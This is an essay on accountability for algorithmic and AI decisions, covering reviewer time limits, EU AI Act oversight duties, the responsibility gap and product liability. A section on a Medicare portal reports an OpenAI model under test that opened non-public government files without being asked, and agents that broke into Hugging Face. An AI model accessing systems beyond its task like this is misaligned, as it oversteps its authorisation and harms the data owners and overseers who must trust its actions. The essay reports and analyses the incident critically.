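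The first claim is too strong as a general rule. Pathologists who read tissue slides with an AI model resisted most of its wrong predictions, and before Robodebt, Australian welfare officers checked discrepancies properly by asking employers for exact pay details. Both groups had their own evidence and the time to use it. The second claim is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have bought if the law had not let it point to a human reviewer. But a reassuring rule plausibly makes a doubtful purchase easier to defend.

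Some policies restrict only decisions that a machine makes entirely by itself, so an agency can escape them by having someone approve every output. EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The restriction can therefore still apply when a bank employee turns down a loan because of the score.

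Green proposes overseeing the institution instead of relying on the individual reviewer. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed reviewers can do their job. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This might have stopped Robodebt, since welfare lawyers would have objected to income averaging as soon as they read about it. But officials left averaging out of the proposal they sent to Cabinet, and they could have left it out of a public document too. Green's proposal covers only government, so it would not help an employee of a private firm.

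### Two minutes per file

A reviewer has real control if her work would change the outcome when the system is wrong. She needs evidence other than the system's recommendation. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they inferred the level from another tank and were misled. A reviewer also needs skill, which requires practice. Two of the three pilots on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, had flown mostly in highly automated aircraft, and they failed to perform a basic recovery after the autopilot disconnected.

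The reviewer also needs enough time, and the authority to reverse a decision without being penalized for it. Somebody must then use her corrections to repair the system or switch it off, or it will keep making the same mistakes.

Suppose a delivery company uses software to recommend which drivers to suspend, and gives a reviewer two minutes to approve or reject each recommendation. In a working day of seven and a half hours, she reviews 225 recommendations. If 5 per cent are wrong, that is about 11 mistakes. Two minutes is long enough to notice that the software has confused two drivers with the same name, so she has real control over that kind of error. But if she needs 20 minutes to read a driver's sick notes and telephone him, she can do this for only 22 drivers a day. If she picked them at random, she would reach about one of the 11 mistakes.

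Her power to reject a recommendation may also be mostly formal. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation, every rejection puts her behind schedule. Green described similar pressure on people who review Gmail account bans, telling the Financial Times that they "are on a tight schedule" with many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

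The company could use the same working day better by having her properly investigate the 22 most doubtful or most serious cases and leave the rest alone. If a good selection method put half of the mistakes among those 22, she would reach five or six mistakes instead of one. About 200 drivers a day would then have no human reviewer, and the company would have to admit it, but that is still better than telling them that a person has considered their case.

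Whoever set the two-minute limit bears most of the blame for a mistake she had no time to find. She would still be responsible for approving files without opening them, or for telling drivers she had looked into their cases when she hadn't.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act lists software intended for decisions about dismissing workers as high-risk, so both articles would probably apply to the delivery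 company and to a small firm whose attendance software recommends dismissals.

Green criticised the 2021 draft of the Act. The final version is stronger because the requirement for competence and authority is now in a binding article, but neither article sets a minimum time per case. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file. The company could reply that it had trained the reviewer and given her a button to reject recommendations. Article 14 also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but a warning did little to protect the students in the flight simulator.

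The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although other laws can waive this for the police and border authorities. Two people who compare the same blurred photographs may make the same mistake, so the second check adds less protection than it appears to. Requiring one of them to look for other evidence, such as where the suspect was when the crime happened, might help more.

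These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as employment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products. Until then, the delivery company can keep its two-minute limit without breaching either article, though it must still obey employment and data protection law.

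### The responsibility gap

Better reviewers would not settle who is to blame when an AI system does something that neither its makers nor its users expected. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that in some of these cases nobody is. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could reasonably have foreseen it.
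2. The makers of a learning machine lack this control and foresight, because its behaviour depends on what it learns and not just on what they wrote.
3. Its users lack them too, because they did not design it and do not supervise everything it does.
4. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
5. So nobody deserves blame for some of the harms that learning machines cause.

*The Case for Outsourcing Morality to AI*, an essay on the website The Broodle, explains that Matthias thought society therefore had to either refuse to develop such machines or accept the gap. He was writing about machines that keep learning while in use. Developers of language models usually stop the model's learning before releasing it, but they still can't predict its reply to every question, so the second step of the argument still applies, though less strongly.

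Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, apply the argument to people who ask chatbots about their health, money or marriages. They feel they are confiding in a counsellor, but no counsellor answers for the advice, and responsibility is spread among designers, service providers, regulators and the users themselves.

Many critics reply that those who deploy a system knowing it is unpredictable are to blame for deploying it. The second and third steps of Matthias's argument concern foreseeing a particular act, but fair blame may require only that a person could foresee the kind of harm that resulted. Air Canada could not have known that its chatbot would give Jake Moffatt the wrong rule about bereavement fares, but it could easily have foreseen that the chatbot would get some fare rule wrong. The same reply applies to a company that offers a chatbot as a health adviser knowing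 it sometimes invents facts.

This reply closes most of the gap but not all of it. Suppose a hospital tests an AI system thoroughly, limits it to tasks it does well, and has good reason to think it will save lives. If the system then harms a patient in a way nobody had seen before, the hospital may have done nothing wrong. But the same is true of a well-tested drug with a rare side effect, and few people regard that as a new moral problem. The remaining gap is a reason to ask how carefully people tested the system. They shouldn't be able to use its unpredictability as an excuse, since they knew it was unpredictable when they chose to use it.

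### Liability without blame

Another reply is that the law can make someone pay without blaming anyone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does this for software. Member states must apply it to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the software runs on a customer's device or on the supplier's computers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a business.

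A victim has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once she has shown that it is likely. In judging whether a product was defective, courts must also consider its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability by relying on this ability, which Matthias thought removed the blame.

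The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless the victim uses it purely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work at all. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a driver who loses his job and wages because a language model got the law on sick leave wrong would still have to claim against his employer. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in other claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

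A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This brings back part of Matthias's problem, which concerned harms nobody could foresee. But proving this is harder than showing that the company's own staff were unaware of the defect. A developer could hardly use this defence for an invented drug dose, since everyone in the industry knows that language models invent things.

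### The agent on the Medicare portal

Compensation doesn't explain what happened, and the company that runs an AI agent may be the only party that knows. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an unreleased model and had asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. On 18 June, without being asked to, the model opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

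OpenAI learnt of this in August, while reviewing its training incidents after its agents had broken into the technology company Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, by emailing a publicly available address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

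On 6 October, a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said it had not gone straight to ministers because people had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He accepted that this was not good enough.

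The breach is a fair test of Matthias's argument. OpenAI gave the agent a harmless task and did not intend what followed. Whether it should have foreseen this kind of behaviour depends on what it knew on 18 June, before the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, which may show whether there were earlier warnings. The Australian government is considering whether the breach broke the law, but the main federal offence of opening restricted data is hard to apply to an act nobody ordered, because it requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised.

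The delay is much easier to judge. People at OpenAI knew about the breach from August and could have reported it the same day, so they had the control and foresight that blame requires. A machine's unpredictability does not excuse what people do after they find out. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. That counts in the company's favour, but it also means that Australia was relying on the company to report on itself.

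Kwon gave Parliament an explanation, so somebody did answer for the breach. But press accounts of the hearing do not identify who decided to wait, which leaves open Dennis Thompson's question about what each official knew and could have done. An apology from a senior executive can satisfy the public without answering that question, although Kwon, unlike a junior engineer, could commit the company to changes.

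OpenAI now says it will notify those affected even before it fully understands an incident. Kwon said it had told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. It has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Australian government is considering a legal duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome one. A fixed deadline would have removed the excuse that the company needed more facts, but a duty to report is of little use unless companies must also look for breaches.

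### When the machine may be right

In all these cases, the system did something wrong. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), asks whether people are owed a human decision even when a machine would reach the same one. She thinks they are in at least some high-stakes cases, particularly when the person deciding already has duties to them, as a judge does to a defendant or a doctor to a patient.

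Susienka's argument rests on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people are entitled to because they are human moral agents. She argues that when a judge sends someone to prison for life, respect requires a person to make the decision, endorse it and bear its weight, and to appreciate what it means for that particular life. A machine can't do this because it lacks self-awareness and doesn't share human vulnerability, so if the judge only reads out the machine's result, nobody has done it, however good the result is. Susienka adds that people who stop making such decisions lose the habit of asking whether the rules are just. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person may start to doubt the law that requires it, while an official who only passes on a machine's output has less reason to.

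The main difficulty is that the machine may be better. Suppose human judges wrongly jail 10 of every 100 defendants who could safely have gone home before trial, and a machine wrongly jails 6. Insisting on human judges would then wrongly jail four more people, who might reasonably think that freedom shows them more respect than a judge's attention. Susienka's claim that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability doesn't resolve this, because doctors rightly tell patients how often an operation succeeds, and a good doctor's personal judgement also draws on what happened to earlier patients. A human decision doesn't guarantee recognition either, since the person deciding may spend only two minutes on the file.

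Susienka can accept much of this. She grants that a machine might sometimes be the best option overall, and that a defendant from a group that judges have long treated unfairly might prefer one. She wants people to admit what they are giving up and to settle in public which decisions to protect. Her argument also allows a doctor to consult an AI system, provided the doctor understands its advice, agrees that it suits the patient and is prepared to defend it, rather than merely reporting the output. Susienka doubts that adding a human with the power to overrule the machine would be enough, because reviewers are under pressure to conform and may end up as "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little control over.

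The essay on The Broodle argues the opposite, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. It draws on the philosopher Lisa Tessman, who holds that life is full of tragic choices in which every option fails someone. When two patients with equal claims need the only ventilator, a doctor cannot avoid letting one down. People often blame her unfairly for choosing the wrong one, and she may torment herself for years. If a machine would choose no worse, letting it decide spares her that blame.

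One objection is that the doctor would still be responsible for handing the choice over. The essay replies that this responsibility is different and lighter, because nobody could blame her for the particular patient the machine picked. It also cites evidence that people punish someone less for a failure if a machine did the task. Other experiments suggest the opposite, so she might not escape as much blame as the essay claims.

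A more serious problem is that if the patients' claims are equal, a lottery would spare the doctor just as well, and everyone could see that it was fair. Otherwise, somebody has to decide whether age or the chance of survival should count, and an AI system can hide that decision behind a result that looks neutral. The essay's best cases therefore seem to be the ones in between, where a machine can assess many small medical differences better than a tired doctor. Even then, the hospital would have to publish the aims it had set for the machine and answer for them. The essay recommends choosing such cases carefully and auditing them.

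The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Susienka is mainly concerned with what the patient is owed and the essay with what the doctor deserves. The air traffic controller in Los Angeles gave a full account of the collision without being punished. A hospital could likewise promise not to discipline the doctor for a tragic choice and still have her meet the family and explain how she made it. The driver's dismissal was not a tragic choice, because the owner could have found out whether the law protected his absences. Any blame she avoided by using a machine would therefore be blame she deserved.
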